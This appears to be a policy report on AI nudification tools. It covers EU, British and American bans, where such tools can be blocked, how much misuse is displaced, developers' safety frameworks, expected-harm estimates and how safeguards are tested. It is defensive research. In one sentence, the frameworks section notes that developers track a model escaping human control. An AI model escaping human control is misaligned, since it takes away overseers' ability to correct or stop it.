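*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) reports that national authorities are the main enforcers, alongside the Commission's AI Office. Grüne complained that Austria had not yet named one, and Ireland's had existed for only five months. Lena Schilling, an Austrian MEP who has been targeted with deepfakes, said that "a ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras".

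On the first day of the ban, the Commission also used a second law, the Digital Services Act. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply*, it sent formal questions to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about what they do to stop these apps from spreading. Unlike most sellers of the apps, Google, Apple and Meta have known addresses and legal departments.

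### British and American laws

Britain bans both the tools and the making of the images. Under *Creating, or requesting the creation of, purported intimate image of adult*, it is an offence to intentionally make a fake intimate image of someone who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes that they do. Asking someone else to make one is also an offence. In January the government announced that it would make both of these priority offences under the Online Safety Act (Hanson and Levitt, 2026, *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). Platforms must take active steps against priority offences rather than wait for reports.

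The offence concerning tools took effect on 29 June 2026, five months before the EU's ban. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) makes it a crime to make, adapt, supply or offer a "thing" for creating fake intimate images, if a reasonable person would see it as meant for that use. A "thing" can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, which probably includes a model file. The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and company directors who knowingly allow the offence commit it too. Sellers have a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent use without consent. Companies that only store the tool for a customer are not liable unless they learn what it is and fail to remove it promptly. A complaint to a hosting company can therefore expose it to prosecution.

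Possessing a tool that makes child sexual abuse images is an offence punishable by up to five years in prison, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, but the new section doesn't make it an offence to possess a tool for making fake nudes of adults. Enforcement may have started slowly, since the Home Office's guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026), came out only in mid-October.

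American federal law acts much later than a ban on the tools would. The TAKE IT DOWN Act punishes people who publish intimate images without consent, real or fake, and since May 2026 it has required platforms to remove reported images within 48 hours. Ding and colleagues point out that the law reaches only the places where images circulate. A woman has to find an image before she can report it, and many targets never find it.

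State laws vary more. Ding and colleagues read 63 of them, from 44 states, and found that only five explicitly target technology companies. Tennessee punishes people who make or distribute software designed for the purpose, which resembles the first case in the EU ban. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue a tool's developer if someone used the tool to make such images and the developer had no reasonable safeguards, which resembles the second. An undressing app that nobody had used yet would break the law in Tennessee but not in Arkansas. In May 2026 Minnesota passed a broader law, which forbids anyone who controls a website or app from letting users undress people in photos with it.

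Some authorities have used existing laws instead. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in August 2024. Italy's data protection authority barred one service from processing Italians' personal data (MLex, 2025). But authorities have to bring these cases one operator at a time, and the operators are often hard to find.

### Where a tool can be stopped

The 11 kinds of technology on Ding and colleagues' map fall into five groups. Some create the images, some distribute them, some help people discover the tools, some provide hosting and other infrastructure, and some handle the money. For six of the points where a company could intervene, the evidence from earlier cases suggests different results:

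| Point | Who can act | What blocking would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer or model-sharing site | Prevents abuse if done before release, but nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| Hosting and domain | Cloud companies, domain registrars | Takes the site offline even for regular customers, until it moves |
| Payment | Card and cryptocurrency companies | Stops sales but not free pictures |
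| Search | Google, Bing, Yahoo | Affects up to a quarter of visits to the ten biggest sites |
| Advertising | Meta, X and others | Affects few visits to the biggest sites, but most visits to some new ones |
| App store | Apple, Google | Removes the app but not the website |

The visit figures come from ISD, which found that more than half of visitors to the ten biggest sites arrived directly. Keeping the sites out of search results and ads can't stop those visitors, but it could reduce the number of new ones, since regular customers must have first heard of the site somewhere. These measures will therefore probably work slowly, and people could easily mistake them for failures in the first few months.

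Mantzarlis and Shultz found that at least two of the sites sent customers' photos to a model they labelled as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba publishes for anyone to download. Alibaba can't withdraw it from people who already have it. The Next Web argues that the new bans leave a gap because they target consumer products but not the underlying models, which remain on sites such as Hugging Face. The gap may be narrower in the EU. Hugging Face also hosts working demonstrations, and in an AI Forensics audit only 3 percent of these moderated their own output. A provider who lets the public undress people with one could fall under the second case in the EU ban. A bare model file is a harder case, because the AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, not as a system in itself.

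The Agora brief *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann et al., 2026) found 22 MEPs on "gateway" sites, which put a politician's biography or portrait next to a link to a nudification tool. These sites don't generate anything, so a ban on AI systems may not reach them. The brief also found that search engines still listed pages from domains that had gone offline, some after authorities seized them, and that 26 MEPs appeared in such results. It recommends that search engines automatically drop a domain once authorities have seized it.

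In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked the big search engines to steer users away from the tools and asked payment companies to cut off sellers. Pressure from payment companies has already led Civitai to remove every model of a real person, which press criticism had not done.

### How much of the misuse moves elsewhere

Removing a tool helps only to the extent that its users don't switch to another. Displacement is the share of blocked misuse that moves to another tool instead of stopping. If b is the fall in misuse at the blocked tool and g is the resulting rise everywhere else, then

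D = g / b

and the true reduction is b × (1 − D).

g is hard to measure because it has to exclude growth that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, a forum with 1,000 requests a week closes, and weekly requests on its rivals rise from 500 to 1,300. If the closure caused the whole rise, displacement is 800 out of 1,000, or 80 percent, and the closure prevented 200 requests a week. If the rivals would have reached 700 anyway, the closure added only 600, so displacement is 60 percent and the closure prevented 400 requests a week.

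A good comparison therefore needs counts from well before the closure, because users may leave early if they see it coming. It also needs counts for every place they might plausibly go, including private channels, and a similar group that the closure did not affect, to show what would have happened without it.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other sexual deepfake forums for a year around the closure of MrDeepFakes and the House vote on the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Activity on one forum surged in March 2025, before either event, which they attribute to users who followed the bill and moved in advance. Activity on the other two rose only afterwards. All three recorded more posts and contributors in that year than MrDeepFakes had in seven, and the researchers found no sign of an overall slowdown. Sections for sexual deepfakes also grew faster than other sections of the same websites in five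 of seven cases.

That comparison rules out the websites' growing popularity as the only explanation, but it can't rule out better technology. Tools that animate a single photo were improving quickly in those months, which would have increased deepfake posting in particular. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the closure and the bill failed to reduce posting on these forums than that former MrDeepFakes members caused the growth. It also counts only people who post. Most of MrDeepFakes' audience just watched, and viewers may have been less willing than posters to look for a new site.

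Earlier, in 2018, Reddit banned a group with over 90,000 subscribers, many of whom moved to MrDeepFakes. That site eventually had more than 650,000 users, but it grew over seven years in which the software became much easier to use, so the ban can't explain a total that large.

Researchers measured a closure in another field more closely. In 2022 several internet companies cut off Kiwi Farms, a forum whose members organise harassment. *No Easy Way Out* (2023) tracks activity there with a statistic that runs from −1, when every later count is lower than every earlier one, to 1, when every later count is higher. It was about −0.9 for posts, threads and active users on the forum, and between 0.82 and 0.94 for activity on the forum's Telegram channels. Users quickly returned once the site was back, and the paper found little sign that members had switched to a rival forum, so the disruption mostly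 moved a community between its own channels. Customers of a nudification site have no such community, and a rival site sells them the same picture for the same price, so they might be less loyal than forum members and would find it easier to switch.

The EU ban could provide better evidence, because it applies in some countries and not others. The ten sites in Mantzarlis and Shultz's check received about 38 million visits in October, of which 6.3 million came from the EU. If visits from the EU fall in 2027 while visits from elsewhere don't, the ban is the most likely reason. Some Europeans will use VPNs to appear to be abroad, which would exaggerate the fall in EU visits and hide any fall elsewhere. Since only one visit in six comes from the EU, a seller could also block EU visitors and keep most of its business.

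The existing traffic figures are a poor baseline because the researchers probably counted different sites. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) gives just over 10 million visits in October 2025 for ten of the top sites. ISD's total for the ten biggest sites works out at about 54 million a month for the following winter, and the figure for October 2026 is 38 million. If these figures were comparable, visits would have risen fivefold in a few months and then fallen by nearly a third before any EU ban applied, which is much less likely.

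Repeating one count with the same list of sites would avoid this, as long as the researchers also added new sites. ISD's check from the United Kingdom would be a good one to repeat because it took place on 1 April 2026, three months before the British offence took effect. In that check, 163 of the 181 sites could be opened.

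## Does demand explain the order in which tools appeared?

The EU's ban on nudification tools came nine years after the first AI face-swaps appeared on Reddit. In the table below, the cost column lists what someone needed to offer the product or to make a fake of one new person.

| Date | Tool or method | Who wanted it | Whom they targeted | Cost to make | Law at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
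| December 2017 | Face-swap videos | Hobbyists and a large audience of viewers | Mostly famous women | Hundreds of pictures and days of processing per face | Most American state laws on intimate images left out fakes |
| June 2019 | DeepNude, then a Telegram bot | People with a photo of one particular woman | Women only, many of them acquaintances | One programmer, free code and 10,000 nude photos | Same gap |
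| 2019 | Cloned voices in fraud | Criminals | Companies, later also families | General-purpose voice software | Fraud already a crime |
| From early 2022 | Financial sextortion | Organised gangs | Teenage boys and young men | Fake profiles and scripts, usually no AI | Extortion already a crime |
| From November 2022 | LoRAs of real people | Hobbyists | Almost all famous women | About 20 pictures and 15 minutes | Patchy, and mostly about sharing |
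| By September 2023 | Mass use of nudification websites | Customers without technical skill | Women, often acquaintances | Resale packages from $20 | Patchy, and mostly about sharing |
| December 2025 | Grok's image editing on X | X users | Mostly women, and some men as a joke | Nothing for the user | Publishing intimate fakes a US federal crime, but no EU or British ban on the tools yet |

If demand decides what people build, software that serves several misuses equally well should spread first in the one with the most demand. Face-swapping is a good test because it works as well on a senator as on an actress. Nearly all the deepfake videos that Deeptrace counted in 2019 were pornography of women, although Vice noted that year that the media and politicians had mostly worried about disinformation. In the non-pornographic ones on YouTube, 61 percent of the people shown were men, including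 politicians and business figures, according to *Behind the Deepfake* (2024). Makers evidently had enough footage of men and knew how to use it, but they rarely used it for pornography.

### Training data and open models

A shortage of male nude photos may well explain why DeepNude worked only on women. If that were the only reason, though, the imbalance should have shrunk once models could depict either sex, and it didn't. In the sample that Hawkins and colleagues labelled by hand, 95.4 percent of the Stable Diffusion models of real people depicted women, as did 97.0 percent of those built on Flux, which is newer and better.

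Downloads also suggest that users were less interested in models of men. Users downloaded the few available ones less than half as often as models of women, though the men may have been less famous. If users had wanted models of men and struggled to find them, those few should have been unusually popular.

Comparing DALL-E 2 with Stable Diffusion in 2022 does not show whether filtered data or closed access prevented abuse of DALL-E 2. Wan, the video model behind two-thirds of the videos in the 4chan study, helps separate the two explanations. Its developers reported removing inappropriate content from the training data, but they released the model for anyone to download. Cui and colleagues note that users can still train it further to produce sexual material. Filtering the data was therefore not enough to protect an open model from people willing to retrain it or use someone else's retrained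 version.

Users also add to the bias in the models they start from. In Wagner and Cetinic's test of popular Civitai models, the versions users had adapted showed a stronger bias towards nude women than the Stable Diffusion models most of them came from. Many of the captions used to train add-ons were generated by software built on an anime site's vocabulary, which has many sexually explicit labels. Training data partly reflects what earlier users wanted, so it can't be treated as a purely technical cause.

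Technical change explains dates and volumes much better than demand does. Uploads of AI models of celebrities jumped when Flux came out, and more people could target private individuals once a single photo was enough to make a deepfake. Neither development explains why so many people wanted sexual images of women in particular.

### Law and enforcement

The lawyer Carrie Goldberg told Vice in 2019 that deepfakes fell outside most state revenge-porn laws because the nudity shown was not the victim's own. That gap made it easier to sell DeepNude openly, but it had existed for years, so it can't explain why DeepNude appeared in 2019 and not in 2015.

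Comparing countries gives no sign that legislation alone kept abuse low. The 2023 survey by Umbach and colleagues included three countries without laws on image-based sexual abuse (Poland, the Netherlands and Denmark) and seven with laws in force or pending. The share of adults reporting such abuse averaged 15.4 percent in the first group and 21.2 percent in the second. This doesn't mean that laws increase abuse. Governments may legislate because abuse is common, and publicity about a law may help people recognise what happened to them. The survey question also covered years before any law existed, and most of the abuse involved real pictures rather than deepfakes.

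Some users respond to the law by changing where they share. *It Takes a Forum* quotes a 4chan user who asked whether the new American law had led to any arrests and was told it had not. Others moved to private groups on Session, an encrypted messaging app, and one said that sharing there "isn't technically covered in the law". A well-known maker reportedly distributed LoRAs only through torrents, a form of peer-to-peer file sharing, because he was American.

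Fraud was illegal long before 2019, and criminals still used a cloned voice that year. But they had no seller who could put a fraud tool on an ordinary website with a price list, as DeepNude's maker did. Weak laws against sexual deepfakes therefore probably help explain why those tools were sold openly to consumers. Fraud gangs also had less need of a simple consumer product, though, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the law.

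### Did advertising find users or make them?

Advertising can't explain why someone built the first product, because there was nothing to advertise until then. It could still explain much of the growth that followed. Monash University professor Asher Flynn, one of the researchers who interviewed perpetrators in Australia, argues that AI tools and the normalising of deepfakes have given "access and motivation to a broader range of people", according to the university's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*.

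Reddit users recommended the most-mentioned nudification app in the data for *It Takes a Forum* at least partly for the rewards it offered. In October 2025, the app's operator changed its terms, reserving the right to cancel reward schemes and remove credits from users' accounts. Mentions then fell sharply, and most of the later ones were complaints about lost credits. The study counted posts, not customers, so it can't show whether fewer people used the app or whether they switched to another one.

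Testing whether advertisements create demand would require visit counts for all the sites in a market. Suppose a social network blocks nudification advertisements in one country, and visits to the advertised site fall from 100,000 to 20,000 a month. If visits to rival sites rise by 80,000, the advertisements had only affected which site people chose. If they rise by 50,000, the advertisements had been generating 30,000 visits that would not otherwise have happened, and if they do not rise at all, 80,000. Comparison with a similar country where the advertisements continued would show how much visits were changing anyway.

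Platforms could get even closer to an answer by checking whether new customers had searched for such tools before seeing an advertisement. Nobody outside the companies has that data. The existing evidence suggests sellers found a group of determined users and attracted curious ones as well, but it doesn't show the proportions.

### Why surveys and marketplaces disagree

On Civitai, 90 percent of the requests for models of real people were for women, and the share among finished models was even higher. But in the 2023 survey, 9.4 percent of men and 6.6 percent of women said that someone had altered an image to show them nude or in a sexual way. These findings can both be accurate because the Civitai figures cover requests and models on one site, while the survey covers people's reports of being targeted.

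Differences in definition explain much of the gap in the totals. *Behind the Deepfake* summarises a 2019 survey of 6,109 people in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, in which 11.3 percent said that someone had made a deepfake or digitally altered sexual image of them. DeepNude was on sale for less than a week that year, so most of these images must have been made with ordinary editing, if respondents remembered and answered correctly. Men already reported more abuse than women in that survey, so this pattern predates the consumer trade in nudification tools.

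But definitions can't explain the whole difference between the sexes, because men also led on the narrower question about deepfake pornography, by 1.6 percent to 0.7 percent. Several other explanations could contribute:

- **Repeated targeting of famous women.** This has strong support. Cui and colleagues found that 50 celebrities accounted for 38 percent of all the celebrity items on 4chan, and surveys almost never reach such women. If all 3,803 people shown on MrDeepFakes lived in countries with 500 million adults between them, a random sample of 16,693 would have about a one-in-eight chance of including even one.
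- **Undiscovered images.** This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. If every targeted man knew, 56 percent of targeted women would have to be unaware for the true rates to be equal. For women to be nine in ten of all targets, their true rate would have to be about 14 percent, with 19 in 20 unaware. Since 1.0 percent of adults admitted making such material, each maker would need to have targeted about seven different women. That seems high for mid-2023, though makers may also have hidden what they did.
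- **Jokes among men.** The evidence is suggestive. Male victims of image-based abuse were about three times as likely as female victims to name a colleague as the perpetrator (4.4 percent against 1.5). Monash University also reports that perpetrators targeted men for humour and humiliation as well as money. None of this shows how many of the images were AI-made.
- **Extortion.** This is well supported as a reason why men report threats. It is a weak explanation for deepfakes, because most offenders use real pictures.

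Careless survey answers would put men ahead only if men answered more carelessly than women. The best-supported explanations are that definitions differ and that some sources count people while others count images. Undiscovered images could matter just as much, but that is still a guess.

Marketplace counts are a better guide than surveys to what sellers build, because they record what users request, download and pay for. Surveys are better for finding abuse that never reaches a public site, including abuse of men.

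### Cases that fit badly

Fraud is the hardest case to explain by demand alone. AI-related complaints to the FBI involved losses of $893 million in 2025, about 25 times the highest estimate of what 85 nudification sites earned in a year. Losses don't measure spending on tools, but criminals clearly had a lot to gain. Even so, no fraud tool became a consumer product like DeepNude, and fraudsters could manage without one. Demand therefore best predicts a dedicated product when many people want the result, can't make it themselves and have no good substitute.

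Demand can also exist for years without producing a tool. 4chan users asked for edited photos long before an app could make them, and the market for pictures of acquaintances emerged only after the technology became cheaper.

Sexual interest in famous people doesn't always lead to image tools either. *Deepfake pornography as a male gaze on fan culture* (2022) contrasts the mainly male audience for deepfake pornography with the audience for fan fiction, stories that fans write about characters and stars. Women write and read much of it, and it includes a lot of sexual content. These fans could already write what they wanted, so a shortage of apps for undressing male actors doesn't prove that few people are interested in them.

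DeepNude presents the opposite problem, because its maker built it with hardly any evidence of demand. He told Vice he did so because otherwise "someone else will do it in a year." Curiosity is enough to start a product that one person can build from free code. Demand had more influence afterward, when users copied the program and successors kept selling the same service. The options for undressing men that some sites now offer may be a better example of a product with few users, although no seller has published figures for them.

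### What customers explain and what targets explain

Who uses these tools helps explain their features, their price and where sellers advertise them. Men and younger adults were more likely to admit perpetration in the three-country survey, according to Hedrih. Sellers design for men. Technical skill matters too. On 4chan, where many users make images on their own computers, 30 percent of reactions to links for commercial nudification products were negative, while about 90 percent of reactions to shared LoRAs were positive. People who lack the skills to make images this way are the natural customers for a cheap website.

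The characteristics of the people shown help to explain which pictures developers could train on, and so how much a fake cost to make. Advertising depends on both the people shown and the customers. Bernard reports that the women in the marketing pictures of the 29 apps Williams studied are almost all white or Asian and appear to be in their late teens or early twenties, but sellers presumably chose them to suit customers' tastes.

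The sex of the target matters most for the harm. Döring and Le argue that a fake sexual image harms a woman more because people already judge women's sexuality more harshly, so she can lose her reputation and her place in a community even though the image is fake. A tool that worked equally well on everyone would therefore still harm women more.

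## Threat models and the choice of safeguards

Companies cannot guard against every misuse at once, so they have to decide which to work on first. Security engineers usually begin with a threat model, a structured account of who might cause harm, why, with what means, against whom and how badly. For photo-editing software, they would ask who might upload a picture of somebody else, what that user could make it do, what would count as a successful attack and how much damage it would cause. They would then look for the steps where a safeguard could stop the attack.

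The choice of safeguards depends on the assumed attacker. *ReVision* (2026), a proposal for checking pictures after an image model has made them, uses a standard threat model. The attacker is a customer who sends prompts and photos to a company's image generator over the internet, and the company controls everything after that, including the final check. The attack succeeds if a prohibited picture gets through, such as one showing nudity, weapons, copyrighted characters or recognisable public figures.

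This threat model is sensible for a company protecting its own service, but it doesn't cover someone who runs a downloaded AI model at home, where no company checks the output. The only real people in the examples are famous. The nudity check should stop a fake nude of a classmate, but it would probably let through a fake bikini picture of her, which is what many people asked Grok for.

### What the developers' frameworks cover

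Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test new models for and what they will do if a model has one. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, works out the minimum abilities a model would need for each, and treats those abilities as a threshold. A model that reaches a threshold needs extra protection, and Google prepares a written case for its safety before releasing it outside the company.

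Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for some of the same dangers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the company's own approach, and its overlapping *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European rules.

| Document | Misuses it covers | Where other misuses go |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts |
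| Google, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation | Google's wider responsibility and safety practices |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | The same three areas as Google | Ordinary product rules, judging by how OpenAI treats persuasion |

All three companies also track dangers that can arise without a malicious user, such as a model escaping human control. None of them has a threshold for sexual image abuse.

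This follows from how the companies define severe harm. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. OpenAI's example of severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Fake nudes of a million women would count as a million separate incidents, so they would never reach that level however much harm they did together. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI tracks a danger under the *Preparedness Framework* only if it is also plausible, measurable, novel and either immediate or irreversible. Sexual deepfakes are plausible and measurable, but they are not severe by OpenAI's definition, and they are not novel because people were making fake nudes with Photoshop long before AI.

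Companies can still deal with a misuse through measures outside these documents. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moves persuasion out of the framework and leaves it to the company's published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. OpenAI also put filters on DALL-E 2 more than a year before its first Preparedness Framework, and they seem to have worked.

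A threshold adds a public commitment tied to release. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards. No similar threshold commits a company to hold back a photo editor that undresses people. xAI had signed a European code covering intimate images and still released Grok's one-click editing, so a written commitment isn't enough by itself. OpenAI's categories may also change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the *Preparedness Framework*.

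The omissions could matter beyond the companies because frameworks of this type served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. European legislators later dealt with sexual images separately by adding the ban on nudification tools. Providers in the EU now need safeguards such as safe prompt design or abuse detection, as Kitson reports, whatever their own frameworks cover.

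### Attackers who know the victim

*Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (Levy and Schneier, 2020) defines an intimate threat as one in which a partner, parent, child or friend violates someone's privacy. Security researchers have mostly overlooked such attackers. The paper cites a review of 40 academic studies of smart-home security, which together considered 29 types of attacker and 100 types of threat but almost entirely omitted domestic abusers.

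"Privacy Threats in Intimate Relationships" describes four common features of these threats. The attacker often has mixed motives, including jealousy, a wish for control and sometimes real concern. He may live with the victim, have power over her and know a great deal about her. Under these conditions, the usual reasoning about whether an attack is worth the effort can fail. Schneier, a co-author, recalls opening a four-digit padlock at home as a child by trying the combinations. Ten thousand possibilities might keep out a burglar, but not a child with unlimited access and a free day.

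Sexual deepfakes fit this account, except that the maker doesn't need the woman's phone or passwords, because a photo from a group chat is enough. Stronger logins therefore won't protect her. His knowledge of her matters most afterwards, when he decides whether to send the picture to her employer, her mother or her new boyfriend.

Partner abusers were already threatening victims with sexual images before nudification tools existed. For *A Stalker's Paradise* (2018), Freed, Palmer and colleagues held focus groups with 39 survivors in New York City and interviewed 50 professionals who worked with survivors. Exposure of intimate images was the most common threat to reveal private information, and at least 25 participants had experience of it. Some abusers claimed that pictures of other people showed the victim, and a convincing fake makes that claim easier to believe. All the survivors were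 women, and nearly all had left their abusers, so the study can't show how common these practices are or how they affect men.

Freed and colleagues found that most attacks needed little skill. They call the typical attacker a "UI-bound adversary" (UI stands for user interface). This person knows the victim's password or demands it, then uses the account through the same buttons and menus as anyone else. More advanced attacks relied on ready-made products such as spyware.

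The people who used Grok to undress women in December 2025 needed only simple requests. Companies often test safeguards by looking for clever ways around them, and such tests can miss harm that people do by using a product as designed. Bellini points out a related gap in tools against phishing and fraud, whose designers mainly have in mind attackers who want money and can overlook a partner who wants control. Such a person won't necessarily stop when the attack becomes unprofitable.

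### Estimating expected harm

A simple formula makes it possible to compare misuses that differ enormously in how common and how severe they are. Over a fixed period, such as a year,

expected harm = N × s × r × h

Here N is the number of users, s is the share willing to attempt the misuse, r is the average number of successful results per willing user, and h is the harm per result.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. An assistant has 10 million users, 1 percent of them are willing to make a sexual deepfake this year, and each of those gets two usable images. If the harm from one image counts as 1 unit, the total is

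10,000,000 × 0.01 × 2 × 1 = 200,000

Suppose that one of the 10 million users wants to build a weapon and has a 0.001 chance of succeeding with the assistant's help. The expected number of successes is 0.001, so this misuse does as much expected harm as the first only if one success does 200 million units of harm. If a death counts as much as 1,000 sexual deepfakes, that is equivalent to 200,000 deaths. A company that ranks the two misuses this way has to assume some exchange rate, though many people will dislike this one or any other.

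The weapon can easily outweigh the deepfakes in this comparison. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least as bad as COVID-19, which has killed more than 7 million people by official counts. At the same exchange rate, that is 7 billion units, so the weapon outweighs the deepfakes if its chance of success is above about 1 in 35,000. The developers' priorities are therefore defensible even on this formula. But nobody can measure a probability that small for an event that hasn't happened, while surveys and request counts give at least a rough idea of how common sexual deepfakes are.

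A large total doesn't by itself justify a safeguard, because the benefit depends on how much harm the safeguard prevents. Suppose a filter stops half the deepfakes and 60 percent of the blocked misuse moves to other tools. It prevents

200,000 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) = 40,000

If the weapon's expected harm were also 200,000, a safeguard that halved the attacker's chance of success and left him no alternative tool would reduce that harm by 100,000. Displacement is a strong reason to prioritize safeguards against weapons when no other model offers the same help.

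Google makes a similar allowance when it decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable. It considers what other public models can do, and judges the added risk as probably low if they are equally capable and have few safeguards. Applying this reasoning to undressing would have been a mistake in Grok's case. Nudification sites had been selling much the same service for years, yet Grok produced an estimated 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A new tool can add a lot of misuse if it is free, needs only one click and appears under the photo.

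The share of willing users, s, is the easiest number to get wrong. The 3.2 percent from the survey of three countries is a lifetime total, but the formula uses the share who will do it this year. If each of those people did it in only one year, and those years were spread evenly over three, the yearly share would be about 1.1 percent, and using 3.2 percent would make the total three times too high. The survey also covers adults in general, not the users of one product. Levy and Schneier cite a yearly figure for a different misuse, from a survey in which 31 percent of participants admitted to snooping through somebody else's phone in the past year.

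Harm also varies widely between images around the average, h. Suppose curious users make 180,000 of the 200,000 images, and each image does 0.5 units of harm, perhaps because most of these users delete the picture. Determined users make the other 20,000, and each of those images does 5.5 units because the users send it to people the woman knows. The average is still 1, but a tenth of the images cause 55 percent of the harm.

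### The argument for ranking safeguards partly by demand

The argument has four premises:

1. The harm from a misuse depends on how many people attempt it as well as on how bad the worst case is.
2. Developers can learn something about demand before a tool becomes popular.
3. Safeguards prevent more if they are in place before release.
4. Money and skilled staff are limited, so work on one misuse delays work on another.

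If these claims are true, developers who look only at the worst case will spend too little on preventing common misuses, and they should give demand some weight when deciding what to work on first.

The first premise is simple arithmetic. The evidence for the second is mixed. People were asking for fake nudes on 4chan long before 2019, but DeepNude's makers expected only a few sales a month. The third is clearly true of open models, because nobody can withdraw them once they are released. It is weaker for a hosted service, which the company can change in a day, though Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images before X restricted it. The fourth is the least certain. Specialists in pathogens and in image filters can't do each other's jobs, so safeguards against the two misuses compete for money more than for people, and a basic check on edited photos is presumably cheap compared with training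 a model.

The most serious objection is that a formula based on averages treats rare catastrophes and recoverable failures alike. A company can improve an image filter after it fails, but it may get no second chance after a pandemic. This is a good reason to keep fixed thresholds for weapons, whatever the demand for them, and not to fund image checks with money from that work. Demand should still count for a lot in dividing the rest of the safety budget among misuses such as spam, fraud and harassment.

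Critics can also object that demand is not fixed. X users made many of their requests to Grok because the button was free and other people were making them too, so xAI could have learned little about January 2026 from a 2024 survey. This objection undermines precise forecasts, but it strengthens the case for early safeguards, since a company that adds an easier tool partly determines how much demand there will be. It would be more useful to estimate s separately for a $10 tool and a free one, and to plan for the higher number.

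A misuse that has never happened leaves no record, so a ranking by demand would put it last. Developers can partly avoid this by looking for older ways of getting the same result. Edited photos, and strangers' nudes passed off as the victim's, were signs of demand for nudification tools before the tools existed. But records can go out of date quickly. Among sextortion reports up to 2023 that explained where the images came from, fewer than 5.5 percent involved AI or ordinary editing. *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026) cites later surveys in which 13 percent of American victims of sexual extortion said the perpetrator had used AI to make the blackmail material, and 41 percent of young Australian victims said it had been digitally manipulated. The questions and samples differ, so the size of the increase is unclear. Some dangers, such as an entirely new pathogen, have no older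 equivalent. For those, Google's method of working backwards from the harm to the abilities it requires is better than any count of demand.

The last objection is that demand data could lead developers to neglect men and boys. A developer who relied on public marketplaces would conclude that there are hardly any male targets, although surveys and sextortion reports show otherwise. Developers can avoid this mistake by counting demand separately for each misuse and including offenders who want money. Better image filters would do little for most boys who face sextortion, since offenders rarely need fakes. These boys need safeguards in messaging apps, such as warnings about strangers who quickly ask for nudes and an easy way to get help.

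### Choosing and testing safeguards

If acquaintances are common targets, developers should test image tools on ordinary photos of people who aren't famous, such as holiday pictures, school portraits and group shots. Testing only celebrity names would miss most of what people requested on 4chan in early 2026. Adult volunteers could donate their photos, as Mantzarlis and Shultz suggest for regulators' tests. The tests should include requests for underwear and swimwear as well as nudity.

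Tests involving children are much harder because making sexual images of them is a crime, even for safety testing. Kale and colleagues report that developers either test a harmless stand-in or avoid such tests. In their own experiment, they trained image models on pictures of people with blonde hair and separate pictures of people in glasses. The models could then produce blonde people in glasses without having seen any. This suggests that removing illegal images from the training data isn't enough, because a model might combine what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children and from adult pornography. Kale and colleagues also cite a study that used glasses as a stand-in for nudity. In that study, a model could still draw children in glasses after the researchers had removed 94 percent of the pictures of children.

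In the United States, child-protection hotlines are allowed to hold illegal images but not to generate them with a model. The police can legally test models but may lack the money or expertise. Kale and colleagues want lawmakers to let approved institutions run such tests securely. Until then, outsiders will mostly have to trust that a developer's safeguards for children work.

The choice of testers matters as well. Freed and colleagues propose safety reviews in which an engineer examines each new feature as an abusive partner would and records how it could be used to harm a victim. Their example is an app that displays a user's recent locations on its welcome page. Most users would hardly miss that display, but a stalker would lose a valuable source of information. An engineer reviewing Grok's editing button in this way would have considered what an angry ex-boyfriend could do with it under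 a woman's photo. People who have worked with victims are better placed to think of such cases than engineers who specialise in breaking filters. Kale and colleagues also recommend consulting survivors, and they warn that this work can traumatise the people who do it.

Victims' advocates could also identify safeguards that could endanger victims. Levy and Schneier note that advocates sometimes advise a victim not to cut off an abuser's digital access, because he may respond with violence. For the same reason, a service that told a user his girlfriend had reported him could put her in danger.

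Checks should work equally well on pictures of men and women. The nudity example in *ReVision* starts from an image of a naked woman, and a developer who tested only such cases wouldn't know how the filter performs on men. Testers could submit matching photos and requests for each sex and compare the share that the tool blocks. This takes little effort, and it would reveal a fault if, for example, the tool blocked 95 of 100 attempts to undress women but only 60 of 100 attempts to undress men. Such a gap would also matter for extortion, since offenders could use fakes to threaten boys who never sent a picture.

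Friction, anything that makes misuse slower or more awkward, should work best on casual users. The share of Grok's images showing people in minimal clothing fell steeply in the two weeks when X was adding restrictions, which is encouraging, though some of the misuse may have moved to Grok's own website. Friction is much less likely to stop someone with a grudge, just as the padlock did not stop the young Schneier.

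In the example with two groups of users, friction that stopped half the curious users and none of the determined ones would prevent 45 percent of the images but only 22.5 percent of the harm. Companies that report the number of images blocked would therefore tend to overstate the benefit.

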